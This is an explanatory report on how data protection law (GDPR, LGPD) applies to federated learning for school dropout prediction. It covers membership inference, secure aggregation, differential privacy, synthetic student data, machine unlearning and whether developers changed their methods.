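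In membership inference, an attacker tries to learn only whether a particular person's record was in the training data. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) gives the example of a model trained on cancer patients' records, where membership suggests that the person has cancer. A common method is to train imitation models, called shadow models, on similar data. The attacker compares how these models behave on records they were trained on and on other records, then looks for the same difference in the real model. Many of these attacks require the attacker to already know that certain records were in the training data.

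If a dropout model is trained on everyone enrolled at the fifty schools, finding out that a child's record was in the training data reveals little more than that the child went to one of those schools. It would reveal much more if the department trained a model only on, for example, pupils in a support programme for drug use.

Federated learning gives no special protection against this. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) points out that a finished federated model can be attacked in the same way as a central one, and that attackers can also try during training. One possible defence after central training is for the department to keep the model on its own server and return only risk scores. Federated learning with a shared model rules this out, because every school receives the full parameters in every round and can study them for as long as it likes.

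### When is a finished model anonymous?

Opinion 28/2024 of the EDPB (2024) rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. For a model to count as anonymous, two things must be insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

- that someone could extract that person's data from the model itself
- that someone could obtain that person's data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

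As with records, the assessment depends on the means that people, including those who get the model by mistake, are reasonably likely to use. A public model may need more testing than one that only employees can reach. The controller must also document its design choices and tests. If a regulator cannot confirm from this documentation that the measures were effective, it can find a breach of the accountability rule.

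Some models are not anonymous because of how they are designed. The EDPB does not consider a model anonymous if it is meant to provide information about people in its training data. This probably excludes a tutoring network that stores a learned profile for each student, like the one Tertulino and Almeida tested. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts from the most similar past pupils, keeps the training records themselves.

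### The case for calling a tested model anonymous

There is a good argument that a simple, well-tested dropout model contains no personal data. If pupils with many absences often leave, that is a fact about pupils in general, and the model's weight on absences would be practically the same without any one child's records. The EDPB guidelines on anonymisation support this reasoning. They suggest comparing what someone could infer about a person from two versions of the data, one produced with that person's records and one without. If the inference works equally well from both, it comes from the population and does not make the data personal. The guidelines also require the risk to be insignificant, not zero.

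Brännvall and colleagues give an example close to the dropout model, in which a hospital wants to release a logistic regression with a handful of coefficients, trained on several thousand patients. The model performs almost equally well on the training and test data, so it has not memorised much. The hospital argues that documentation is enough, without running any attacks. Brännvall and colleagues leave the legal question open but think evidence of this kind could identify low-risk releases.

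This argument can fail because the test applies to every individual. Suppose one column records a rare disability that only one of the 20,000 pupils has, and the weight for that column starts at zero. Only this pupil's record can change the weight, so a positive weight shows that the pupil left and a negative one that the pupil stayed. Without this pupil the weight would stay at zero, so the model fails the with-and-without comparison despite having very few parameters. Merging rare categories before training avoids the problem, but someone has to look for them, and in federated learning nobody sees the combined file.

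Testing has limits too. The EDPB says in its opinion that a model's resistance to known attacks is evidence only that it resists those attacks. Brännvall and colleagues add that a failed attack may just mean that the test was weak. If a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, it will flag about 20 of the 20,000 pupils by chance, and that number will often vary by four or five, so several pupils who really are exposed could go unnoticed. Brännvall and colleagues therefore want tests validated in advance on cases where the leakage is known, and results reported for the most vulnerable records as well as on average. In federated learning, each school would have to run its part of the test, because only the school knows which pupils were in its training data.

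The argument is convincing for a small logistic regression with common columns, large numbers of pupils and a check for rare values. It is much weaker for a neural network whose developer has tried only one attack. The draft guidelines may also change, since the EDPB took comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). Even if the model is anonymous and so falls outside the law, the law still covers its training and every risk score for a current pupil, because both use personal data.

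### A request for erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives pupils a right to have their data erased, for example if they withdraw consent or the school used the data unlawfully. The right does not apply where the school needs the data for a public task, or where erasure would seriously impair research. Article 18 of the LGPD lets pupils demand deletion of data that are excessive or unlawfully used, and of data used with their consent, with some exceptions. Many requests to public schools will therefore fail, but a project that relies on consent has to expect some valid requests.

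When a request to erase a pupil's data is valid, the school deletes the record and leaves it out of future training. The department should also delete any stored updates that contain the pupil's data. The finished model can stay in use if it is anonymous. If it still contains data about the pupil, the controllers have to remove the data or replace the model.

It may be impossible to tell which case applies. Brännvall and colleagues describe a company that finds no significant leakage across its training records and then receives an erasure request from one person. The company can learn little about one individual from a test over thousands of records, and once it has deleted the original training data, it cannot repeat the comparison with and without that person.

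Machine unlearning means removing a person's influence from a trained model. Exact unlearning retrains at least part of the model without that person's record. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing parameters, which takes less computation but makes it hard to verify that the influence is gone. Whether either method satisfies the right to erasure is an open legal question, which the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation do not address.

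In federated learning, exact unlearning means retraining from the start with all fifty schools, because the pupil's record influenced the shared model in earlier rounds and the other 49 schools then trained from that model. Subtracting the school's latest update would not remove all of that influence. Retraining a logistic regression takes little computing, but every school has to take part, and a school that has left the project or deleted its old records cannot. Every school must then replace its copy of the model. A controller normally has one month to respond to a request, which can be extended by two more, so waiting for next year's retraining is risky.

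Retraining can also expose the pupil who asked for erasure. Suppose each school takes one step per round, and retraining starts from the same parameters as the original training. In the first round, the school's old and new sums differ only by the missing pupil's contribution. A server that kept the old update can subtract the new one from it and recover the pupil's record by the same division as before. Starting from different parameters or deleting the old updates prevents this.

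### Decisions about pupils

The rules on automated decisions apply once the model is in use, regardless of where it was trained. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Recital 71 adds that such decisions should not concern children.

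Offering extra tutoring to every pupil above a risk threshold would probably not affect anyone significantly enough, but using the score to move pupils to a vocational track or withhold a grant would. In those cases, the school needs a person who can really change the outcome. A head teacher who signs whatever list the software produces doesn't meet that standard.

The score itself can count as the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a German credit agency was making an automated decision when it calculated a score that lenders relied on heavily. By the same reasoning, a department that sends risk scores to schools could fall under Article 22 if the schools almost always follow them.

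Article 20 of the LGPD lets people request a review of decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect their interests, which covers more decisions than the European rule. Congress wanted to require a human reviewer, but the president vetoed that requirement in 2019, so the article does not include it. The controller must also explain the criteria and procedures behind the decision on request, but it may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

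A school can explain a logistic regression score by showing how much absences, marks and other items added to it. The school will find it much harder to explain why absences carry so much weight if the model learned that weight from 49 other schools whose records it cannot see. A reviewer who knows the pupil can still overrule the score, for example because the absences were for a harvest or a hospital stay.

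## What do noise, encryption and artificial records add?

Federated learning leaves two possible leaks. The server can study each school's update, and anyone who has the finished model can study that. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, separates these problems in *Privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs)* (2023). A technique provides input privacy if whoever runs the computation cannot see the personal data that go into it. It provides output privacy if it reduces the risk that someone can infer personal data from the result. The ICO rates the techniques as follows:

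| Technique | Input privacy | Output privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning alone | No | No |
| Secure multi-party computation, which includes secure aggregation | Yes | No |
| Differential privacy | No | Yes |
| Synthetic data alone | No | No |

### Adding up updates without seeing them

The server needs only the sum of the schools' updates to average them. Secure aggregation gives it the sum and hides the individual updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) presents a version designed for phones. Each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one adds to its value and the other subtracts.

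Suppose schools A, B and C hold the values 4, 7 and 9. The mask for A and B is 5, the mask for A and C is −2, and the mask for B and C is 3:

| School | True value | Masks | Value sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 − 2 | 7 |
| B | 7 | −5 + 3 | 5 |
| C | 9 | +2 − 3 | 8 |
| Sum | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The server receives 7, 5 and 8, which still add up to 20. Real systems draw the masks from a huge range, so a masked value looks random. Each school multiplies its parameters by its number of records before masking them, so the server can calculate the weighted average.

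If C's connection fails after A and B have sent their values, the server gets a total of 12 instead of 11, because the masks A and B shared with C no longer cancel. Before sending their values, the schools therefore give one another pieces of the secrets used to generate their masks, so that those still connected can help remove the masks that don't cancel. Bonawitz and colleagues' method works even if up to a third of the participants drop out, which would be 16 of the fifty schools.

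Secure aggregation has almost no effect on accuracy, but every pair of participants needs a mask. Fifty schools form 1,225 pairs, while 1,000 pupils' devices form almost half a million. *Turbo-Aggregate* (2020) puts the practical limit of this design at hundreds of participants and proposes a method whose workload grows more slowly. No study seems to have measured the overhead on student data. Tertulino and Almeida include secure aggregation in their design for a tutoring app but leave it to a future deployment.

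With secure aggregation, the department receives an update based on all 20,000 pupils rather than one school's 400. This makes it easier to argue that the server holds no personal data, and also helps with the legal requirements for data minimisation and security. With only two participants, secure aggregation would still hide each update from the server, but not from the other participant.

It also fails for any parameter that only one participant changes. Tertulino and Almeida point out that this exposes the learned profiles in their network, since only a student's own device trains that student's profile. Their server also sends everyone's profiles to every device taking part in a round. They suggest removing the profiles or keeping each on its own device. The fifty schools would have the same problem with a column for a disability that only one school records.

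Secure aggregation also makes mistakes harder to find, because the server can no longer check individual updates. The schools would have to check their data against common rules before training.

The term "secure aggregation" can be misleading. Tertulino uses it for a step in which the server takes an ordinary weighted average, so the server has access to every school's update. A department buying a federated system should ask the supplier whether the server can read individual updates.

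Alternatively, homomorphic encryption lets the server add up encrypted updates without decrypting them. *Privacy Preservation in Federated Learning* (Truong, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that it required too much computation to be practical for training on large datasets. Adding up a few thousand parameters takes much less computation, so it would probably be practical for the fifty schools. But whoever holds the secret key can decrypt the individual updates, so the key must not be on the department's server.

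Both methods produce the same final model as ordinary federated averaging, so encrypting the updates does not stop that model from revealing that a particular pupil left school.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a result. Liu, Shakya and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing privacy in learning analytics using differential privacy*, give the standard definition. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data. A randomised procedure $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $T$,

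$$\Pr[M(D) \in T] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in T]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) gives stronger protection. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a pupil's record is in the data. The definition limits how sure the attacker can become after seeing the result:

| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Attacker's highest possible certainty | Standard deviation of noise on a count |
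|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 14 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 1.4 |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 0.14 |

Liu and colleagues describe values up to 1 as strong protection and values between 1 and 10 as a reasonable balance. At 10, though, the guarantee alone provides almost no protection, so any real protection depends on attackers doing much worse than the theoretical limit allows.

The last column of the table applies to a published count, such as the number of at-risk pupils. Adding or removing one pupil changes the count by at most 1, so it is enough to add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale $1/\varepsilon$, which has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$. Noise with a standard deviation of 14 is an error of less than 1 per cent in a district with 2,000 at-risk pupils, but it makes the figure useless in a school with 20, where the published number is wrong by more than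 10 over a third of the time.

The privacy losses from several releases add up. Ten counts of the same pupils at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ together give $\varepsilon = 1$, so a school that publishes new figures every week soon uses up its privacy budget. The guarantee also has to cover the right unit. If it covers only one answer in a tutoring log, it gives much weaker protection to a pupil who has given a thousand.

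### Noise during training

A trained model is also a result, so the same definition applies to it. The usual method for neural networks is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which changes each training step:

1. The computer calculates a separate gradient for each pupil.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to $C$.
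4. It divides the sum by the number of pupils and adjusts the parameters.

For a pupil with 10 absences, no free meals and an error of 0.2, the gradient is 2 for absences, 0 for free meals and 0.2 for the constant, so its length is about 2. With $C = 1$, clipping roughly halves all three numbers. After clipping, no pupil can change the sum by more than 1, and the noise hides changes of that size.

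The amount of noise needed depends on the number of steps. Suppose training the dropout model takes 100 steps, each using all the records, and the whole run has to meet $\varepsilon = 1$. DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, which needs a slightly looser definition with a small number $\delta$ added to the right-hand side. With $\delta$ at 0.00001, the noise on each sum needs a standard deviation of about 37. The 1,000 leavers at the fifty schools can contribute up to 1,000 to a sum, so the noise does little harm, but the 20 leavers at one school can contribute at most 20. Some of the noise cancels out over the 100 steps, but a school that trained alone would still get a much less reliable model.

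The same arithmetic applies to a small group within the fifty schools. If only 20 of the leavers have a disability, the parameter for disability gets as much noise as any other but has far less data to outweigh it.

Clipping makes this worse for rare outcomes. If the model starts by predicting a 5 per cent risk for everyone, its error is −0.95 for a pupil who left and 0.05 for one who stayed. If both pupils have the same absences and marks, the leaver's gradient is 19 times as long, so clipping mainly reduces the influence of leavers, the pupils the model is meant to identify.

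The same pattern has appeared in experiments outside education. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov, 2019) found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for under-represented groups. A model that classified faces by gender was already less accurate on black faces than on white ones, and private training widened the gap. No equivalent test by sex, ethnicity or disability seems to have been done on student records, and schools would need one before relying on a model trained with added noise.

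### What noise has cost on student data

In an early study, Gursoy and colleagues (2017) predicted students' grade averages after applying several anonymisation and differential privacy techniques. Van Haastrecht and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 76 per cent to between 45 and 63 per cent. That range includes techniques other than differential privacy, so it does not show how much noise alone reduces accuracy.

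Liu and colleagues' newer results are much better. They used logistic regression on over 30,000 records to predict which Open University students would pass. They tried adding noise to the data, during training or to the predictions, with values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 10,000. They judged noise on the predictions at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to be the best compromise, with almost no loss of accuracy.

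That is encouraging for large datasets, but some of the results are odd. Adding noise to the data reduced accuracy the least, though earlier research had found the opposite. With noise added during training, the loss went up and down as $\varepsilon$ rose to 10, instead of falling steadily, so chance may have affected the figures.

The experiment also provides little evidence of how well the noise protected anyone. Liu and colleagues attacked the models to find out who was in the training data, and measured leakage as the share of members the attack correctly identified minus the share of non-members it wrongly identified as members. Leakage was only around 0.02 even at $\varepsilon = 10{,}000$, when there is practically no noise, so the noise had little leakage to reduce. This fits the view that a simple model trained on many students reveals little about any of them.

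The researchers warn that differential privacy is poorly suited to small datasets, especially those with fewer than 50 people. Some of their methods took several hours to run, although logistic regression normally trains in seconds on a dataset of that size.

### How a computer makes artificial students

*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) describes synthetic data as artificial records meant to mimic the statistical properties of real ones. A school could send a developer such records instead of its own files. The ICO's *Synthetic data* distinguishes fully synthetic files from partially synthetic ones, which keep some real columns. A file with invented birthdays but real marks is partially synthetic, and a teacher might still recognise someone in it.

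Diaz Ramos, Luzi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Educational Data with Empirical Marginals*, describe a fairly simple generator called a copula, which works in three stages:

1. It records how the values in each column are distributed, then replaces each pupil's values with their ranks. A pupil might have more absences than 90 per cent of pupils and better marks than 20 per cent.
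2. It converts the ranks to a common bell-shaped scale and measures how strongly the columns are correlated.
3. It draws random ranks with the same correlations and looks up the matching values. An artificial pupil might come out at the 80th percentile for absences and the 30th for marks.

Other generators use neural networks. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces records, another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training them against each other improves both. A variational autoencoder learns to compress records into short codes and then produces new records from random codes.

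Diaz Ramos and colleagues add noise to the column distributions and the correlations, for a stated total of $\varepsilon = 1$. But their published formula adds noise at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ to each column separately. Since privacy losses add up, a dropout file with 36 columns would reach 18 before counting the correlations, unless the software divides the privacy budget between columns. A school that uses such a tool should have someone check how it calculates $\varepsilon$.

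### How useful are artificial students?

The simplest test of fidelity is to compare each column, and each pair of columns, in the real and synthetic files. A more practical test is to train a model on synthetic records and evaluate it on real ones. Diaz Ramos and colleagues ran both tests on five datasets, two of them about students. The copula matched the real distributions best, but models trained on its records were 17 per cent less accurate on average than models trained on real ones. The drop was 9 per cent for a variational autoencoder and 26 per cent for an adversarial network. Diaz Ramos and colleagues also note that generators tend to distort rare groups first. In education, these may be the students whom researchers most want to study.

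Fields and colleagues found a larger loss in retention data. When they trained on the output of a copula generator, accuracy fell from 86.4 to 71.0 per cent, and the share of positive cases that the model identified fell from 87 to 43 per cent. The model may have been less accurate than always predicting that a student leaves, which would be right 78 per cent of the time according to the published class counts. That comparison is rough, because the other reported figures do not fit those counts. The original benchmark data were also synthetic. Adding differential privacy at $\varepsilon = 1$ reduced performance further, and the models were unusable at lower values of $\varepsilon$.

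In *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026) tested whether researchers could draw correct conclusions from synthetic data. They used three years of e-book logs from a lower-secondary school, with 120 pupils a year. For each year, they gave large language models a few noisy statistics at $\varepsilon = 1$ and had the models write programs that generated artificial pupil records. Four researchers analysed these records and then asked for checks on the real data.

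The average score for how well findings held up was 36 per cent. Of 25 requests, 8 produced findings with no support in the real data, 16 produced findings with partial support, and only 1 had most of its findings confirmed. One likely reason is that the artificial pupils were based on so little real data. The language models received only 12 statistics about the real pupils, showing how often low, average and high achievers did no reading at each of four times of day. The models filled in nearly everything else from general ideas about how pupils study. A neural generator with the same privacy budget matched the real data about as well, so the small number of pupils was probably a problem too.

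*Causal-Privacy Audit Workflow for Synthetic and Distilled Data in Dropout Support* (2026) warns that synthetic data can closely resemble the original records but still distort the estimated effects of an intervention. If the synthetic data understates the link between unpaid fees and dropout, for example, a university might spend its money on tutoring when grants would have kept more students.

### Why resemblance does not prove anonymity

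Many studies test privacy by measuring how far each synthetic record is from the nearest real one. Chinodakufa, Shafin and Ahmed (2026) did this with 10,000 student records in *Synthetic Data in Education*. Methods that mostly copied real students' records had distances near zero. A variational autoencoder had the highest possible distance score and kept 83.3 per cent of predictive performance. The researchers concluded that it gave complete privacy protection.

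An artificial record can differ greatly from every real record and still reveal that a particular pupil was in the data. Suppose only one pupil in the fifty schools missed 180 days, and a generator draws each column's values independently from the real records. An artificial pupil with 180 absences will have somebody else's marks and family income, so it will be far from every real record. But the number 180 can appear only if the pupil who missed 180 days was in the data.

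Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025), in *The DCR Delusion*, tested the problem on more than 10,000 synthetic datasets, none of them about students. In seven of the nine combinations of data source and generator, every synthetic dataset passed the usual distance tests. Yet an attack could tell, with an AUC above 0.8, whether some unusual people's records had been in the training data. Ordinary people were at risk too. In one census dataset, the attack did clearly better than guessing for 20 per cent of the people in the training data.

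Attacks are a better test, but as with trained models, a failed attack proves little on its own. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) reports that synthetic health data at $\varepsilon = 10$ withstood a membership attack. The test covered only eight people and used a simple distance-based attack, so a stronger attack might have succeeded.

### What regulators accept

Regulators treat these techniques as safeguards and do not approve any of them in advance. In its 2023 guidance, the ICO says they are no "silver bullet", because most of them still involve personal data and need a lawful basis. It recommends combining techniques that protect inputs with techniques that protect outputs. UKAuthority's *ICO provides considerations for use of federated learning* reports that organisations using federated learning should carry out an impact assessment, combine the method with other techniques if they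 find a risk, and use a motivated intruder test, in which a determined person without specialist skills tries to identify someone.

The ICO considers synthetic data anonymous only if nobody can infer the original personal data from them. It suggests removing unusual records or adding differential privacy, and accepts that less noise may be enough in a secure research environment. It also says that in some cases no acceptable balance between privacy and usefulness exists. DARE UK's *Are synthetic health data 'personal data'?*, a report for the UK medicines regulator, found that regulators and lawyers presume synthetic patient data to be personal unless someone shows that the risk of identification is remote. The same presumption will probably apply to pupils' data.

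The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation include a comparison with and without a person's records. This is close to the definition of differential privacy, so a small and correctly calculated $\varepsilon$ is good evidence of anonymity in the EU. But the guidelines do not specify when to use noise or synthetic data, as the commentary *Anonymisation After SRB* points out, so a controller has to justify its own choice.

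Research projects can benefit from these techniques even if the data stay personal. According to Digital Watch's *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*, the EDPB's research guidelines list privacy-enhancing technologies among the safeguards, along with pseudonymisation and secure processing environments. The LGPD also leaves the choice of technique open, and its test of reasonable effort applies to noisy and artificial records as to any others.

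### What would suit the fifty schools?

If the schools train the dropout model together, secure aggregation is worth using from the start. It needs more software but reduces accuracy very little, and the original design can handle fifty participants. The schools should first agree on common columns and merge rare categories, because the masks do not protect a parameter that only one school changes.

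Whether to add noise depends on who will receive the model. If only the fifty schools use a small logistic regression that has passed a leakage test, the noise may do more harm to small groups of pupils than the remaining risk justifies. If the department wants to publish the model or give it to other states, differential privacy is much more valuable, because nobody can control who will attack the model or how.

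Secure aggregation reduces the total noise needed. In the earlier calculation, the sum of all the gradients needed noise with a standard deviation of 37. If the server receives each school's contribution separately, every school has to add that much, and the standard deviation of the total noise is about 260. If the server receives only the sum, each school can add noise with a standard deviation of about 5, which gives the required 37 for the total. The department should then compare the noisy and noise-free models on pupils with disabilities and other small groups, and keep the noisy one only if it still identifies the pupils in those groups who are likely to leave.

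Synthetic records are a poor choice for training this model but a good one for writing the software. In their work with the Concordia records, Fields and colleagues used mock students with random but plausible values, such as a grade average between 0 and 4, that had no statistical connection to real students. Researchers at three universities used these mock records to write and test their code. Concordia then reviewed the code, ran it on the real records and returned mainly summary results. One researcher needed a result for each student, so Concordia added noise to those results before returning them.

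The software company could work with the fifty schools in the same way. Its engineers would need only the column names and the range of values in each, and the final model would lose no accuracy, because it would train on real records. The main drawback is that the schools would need someone who can read the code well enough to notice if it copies out pupils' data.

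## Have developers changed their methods because of the law?

Very few developers in education seem to have adopted federated learning outside experiments, and no known case shows that the GDPR or the LGPD was the reason. No school system or tutoring company appears to have reported training a model this way on its students' live records, though some may do so privately, since companies rarely publish how they train their models. The papers that cite the law as their motive mostly describe simulations. The best-documented projects that keep real records where they are stored are American and mostly use other methods.

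### Schools that exist only in the experiment

Fachola and colleagues present federated learning as a way to deal with the legal and ethical issues of using sensitive student data. One of them works at Ceibal, which runs Uruguay's national programme for technology in schools, so the paper has a connection to a real education system. But its 77 "schools" are samples from one online platform's public dataset. Tertulino and Almeida call their set-up for predicting at-risk students a "federated simulation", in which seven course modules at one university represent separate institutions.

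The Brazilian mathematics scores and the ASSISTments tutoring logs were also in one place before researchers divided them into simulated clients. In all four studies the researchers trained a central model for comparison, so the law evidently did not stop them from doing so. Simulation is a sensible way to measure accuracy, but it can't show whether a real developer would have pooled the records if the law had been different.

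McMahan and colleagues published federated averaging in 2016, two years before the GDPR began to apply. They appealed to data minimisation, but took the principle from a 2012 White House report on consumer privacy.

### Projects that use real institutions

The University of Delaware's *Delaware Federated Learning Pilot* is the closest thing to a federated deployment in education. Five institutions plan to train a shared model by exchanging only model updates. However, the model will first be used to write and assess case studies for teaching, and its training data are cases that instructors write or approve, so the pilot avoids most of the problems that student records raise. The university has not published any results or named its partners.

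SafeInsights, a much larger project, sends researchers' code to the learning platforms that hold student data. It lists ASSISTments and Khan Academy among its partners and says the US National Science Foundation is funding it with $90 million. Rice University, which hosts the project, says people will check the combined results for identifiable information before researchers receive them. This is remote analysis, and the platforms don't take part in rounds of training to build one shared model.

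Fields and colleagues also sent code to the data. They did not use federated learning because it assumes that every participant can run its own training, and they thought the extra computing might outweigh the benefits for a few universities with small samples. OpenMined, their software partner, describes the work in *NAIRR Project on Privacy-Preserving Student Retention Research*. The first call was in March 2024, the ethics board approved the use of real records in January 2025, and the first outside researcher's code ran on them that April. The first installation took over two months. A later one took two hours, so the software is probably not the lasting obstacle, but somebody still has to read each submission before it runs.

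Only Concordia supplied records, so the project did not have to combine data from several universities. OpenMined describes that as the next step.

These projects are all in the United States, where the GDPR and the LGPD do not normally apply to a university's records on its own students. Fields and colleagues cite FERPA and institutional policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Privacy-Preserving Research Models Essential for Large Scale Education R&D Infrastructure* lists four barriers to using data from learning platforms: privacy risks, unclear law, cautious institutions and a lack of trusted intermediaries. Law in general may therefore have encouraged these designs, but European or Brazilian law was not needed to produce them.

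Central storage of student records has continued under the GDPR's rules. England's National Pupil Database combines records from schools across the country, and the UK kept a nearly identical version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Privacy International's *From Playground to Database* reports that the government has collected these records by name since 2002 and keeps them indefinitely. Privacy International objects to this on the children's behalf. Whether or not it is right about the law, the government has kept running the database for years after the GDPR took effect.

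*Federated learning in healthcare* (2026) reviews the gap between simulated and real projects in medicine. Nobody seems to have done the same for education.

### What schools and universities did instead

The 2025 review by Ismayilzada and colleagues gives a better picture of what the GDPR changed in education. It identifies three continuing problems for research on student data:

- **The timing of consent.** Learning platforms record activity all the time, and researchers often think of new questions later, so projects that rely on consent may have to ask again.
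- **Re-identification.** Coded records carry this risk, while fully anonymous ones no longer let researchers follow a student from one term to the next.
- **Scarce resources.** Many schools have no data protection officer to oversee compliance.

The institutions in the review responded mainly by changing how they managed data. Universities set up central data protection offices and systems that delete old records automatically. A group of European schools gave families a dashboard to see what the schools collected and refuse non-essential tracking. A network of technical colleges limited what each employee could see, so teachers could view marks but not home addresses. Schools also signed stricter agreements with their software suppliers.

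None of these examples involves federated learning, which Ismayilzada and colleagues recommend as a future investment. The review could have missed a project, but its examples suggest that the GDPR has affected who can open a student's file, and for how long, more than how developers train models.

### Did the GDPR make companies store less data?

Economists have better data on companies in general. In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues studied 37,304 customers of a large cloud-computing provider from July 2015 to March 2020. They compared firms that used only European data centres with similar firms that used only American ones. Two years after the GDPR began to apply, the European firms stored about 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less computing than the American firms' usage would predict.

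This method is called difference-in-differences because it compares how much each group changed. If an American firm's storage grows from 100 to 200 terabytes while a similar European firm's grows from 100 to 148, the method counts the European firm as storing 26 per cent less, although it stores more than before.

Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR made data about 22 per cent more expensive to use. Because data are a small part of most firms' costs, total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. The increase in data costs was smaller for larger firms.

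In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review, Martin and von Grafenstein reject this study as evidence that the law slowed the use of data. The GDPR regulates computing on personal data as well as storing it, so they see no reason to assume that it mainly made storage more expensive. They also find it implausible that storage fell most in manufacturing, which uses less personal data than software or services. They suggest instead that the AI boom could have widened the gap in cloud use without any change in the law, since AI investment more than doubled in the US between 2018 and 2020 but stagnated in Europe.

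That is a serious objection. Demirer and colleagues compared firms in the same industry with similar earlier cloud use, and got similar results when they left out firms with several cloud providers or looked only at start-ups. But these checks do not account for a boom that was stronger on one side of the Atlantic.

Even if the estimate is right, it is weak evidence about schools. The study has no separate figures for education, and the researchers could not see what data the firms held or how they used it. A drop in cloud storage could come from a tutoring company moving to federated learning or from a shop deleting an old mailing list.

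Patents are more direct evidence of methods. In *Data-Biased Innovation*, Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024) examined AI patent applications from 57 countries between 2010 and 2021. Applicants more exposed to the GDPR moved towards methods that need less data, and the change came mainly from firms based in the EU. Martin and von Grafenstein put the shift at a 1.6 per cent rise in data-saving patents and a 1.5 per cent fall in data-intensive ones, and report a 1.1 per cent fall in EU firms' AI patents overall.

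There is some evidence that the law has a small effect on which methods companies develop. The data-saving methods that Martin and von Grafenstein list are hand-written rules, Bayesian statistics, transfer learning (adapting a model trained for another task) and synthetic data. Federated learning is not on the list, which makes sense because it leaves data where they are stored but doesn't reduce how much is needed. Schools and university researchers seldom apply for patents, so patents are a poor measure of what they do.

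### The other choices open to a developer

A developer who finds it hard to pool the fifty schools' records has several options:

| Response | What it avoids | Main drawback for the fifty schools |
|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Copying pupils' files | Every school or municipality has to run the software |
| Sending code to the data | Giving outsiders the files | Somebody at each site has to check the code and results |
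| Collecting less | Unnecessary or sensitive columns | The model may be less accurate and harder to check for bias |
| One model per school | All sharing | Each school has about 16 leavers to learn from |
| A contract that bans the supplier from training | Reuse for the supplier's products | The supplier's product cannot learn from these pupils |
| Public data | Collecting new records | The pupils may be different, and the files may disappear, as Inep's did |
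| Abandoning the project | All training | Pupils who need help may go unnoticed |
| A general-purpose language model | Building a training set | Staff and pupils may type in personal data |

Some of these measures work well together. The department could remove the columns it does not need, pool the remaining data and forbid the software company to reuse it. That is much simpler than federated learning and satisfies many of the same legal duties, provided the department has authority to pool the data. A contract clause takes little effort to write, but an agreement like Microsoft's with a teachers' union does not replace one.

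A school that abandons the model can still help its pupils. It can contact every family whose child has missed ten days, which requires no training data. If that rule finds nearly as many of the pupils who will drop out as a trained model would, the schools have lost very little because of the law.

Federated learning is most useful when each school has too few records to train a model alone, no central body is allowed to hold the records, and the schools have staff to run the system. These conditions rarely occur together in education. Small schools most need shared training but have the fewest technical staff, while authorities with enough staff often already have a central database. This may explain the lack of deployments better than the law or the technology does.

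### What changes when a school buys a general-purpose model?

A large language model can explain a mathematics problem or comment on an essay without any training on the school's records. For those tasks, the school now has to ask what pupils and teachers type, how long the supplier keeps it, and whether the supplier uses it for anything else, instead of whether the school may gather 20,000 files.

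Health data is harder to keep out of a chat tool than out of a file used to predict dropout. A department can leave health columns out of the file, but it can't control what a 13-year-old writes in a chat. A pupil who asks for help with an essay about her family may mention her father's cancer, and the supplier then holds health data that nobody planned to collect. The school can reduce this risk, but not eliminate it, by giving pupils accounts without real names, warning them about sharing personal details, and limiting the tool to certain tasks.

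AI companies' terms for training on user data depend on the kind of account. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and Microsoft said that by default they did not train their general models on what users typed into the education versions of their products. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on the chats of users who allowed it and keep those chats for up to five years. The change did not apply to Claude for Education. A teacher who pastes pupils' essays into a personal account may therefore give a company rights it would not have under the school's contract. These terms change often, so the school has to check the version in its contract.

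A supplier that promises not to train on chats may still keep them to investigate misuse, or analyse them to improve the product. Given the Danish regulator's decision on Google's school software, a Danish municipality would need to check for these uses too. Deletion periods also have exceptions. Between May and September 2025, a US court order in a copyright case required OpenAI to keep chats that consumers had deleted. The order did not cover ChatGPT Edu, the version for universities.

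If the supplier does use pupils' chats to train its next model, the original question applies to essays and conversations instead of attendance files.

A language model does not fully replace a dropout model, because it has not learned how absences and marks related to dropping out at these fifty schools. A teacher could paste in a class's records and ask who is at risk, but the school would still be using personal data to score pupils, and would need to test the answers against real outcomes, as with any other model.

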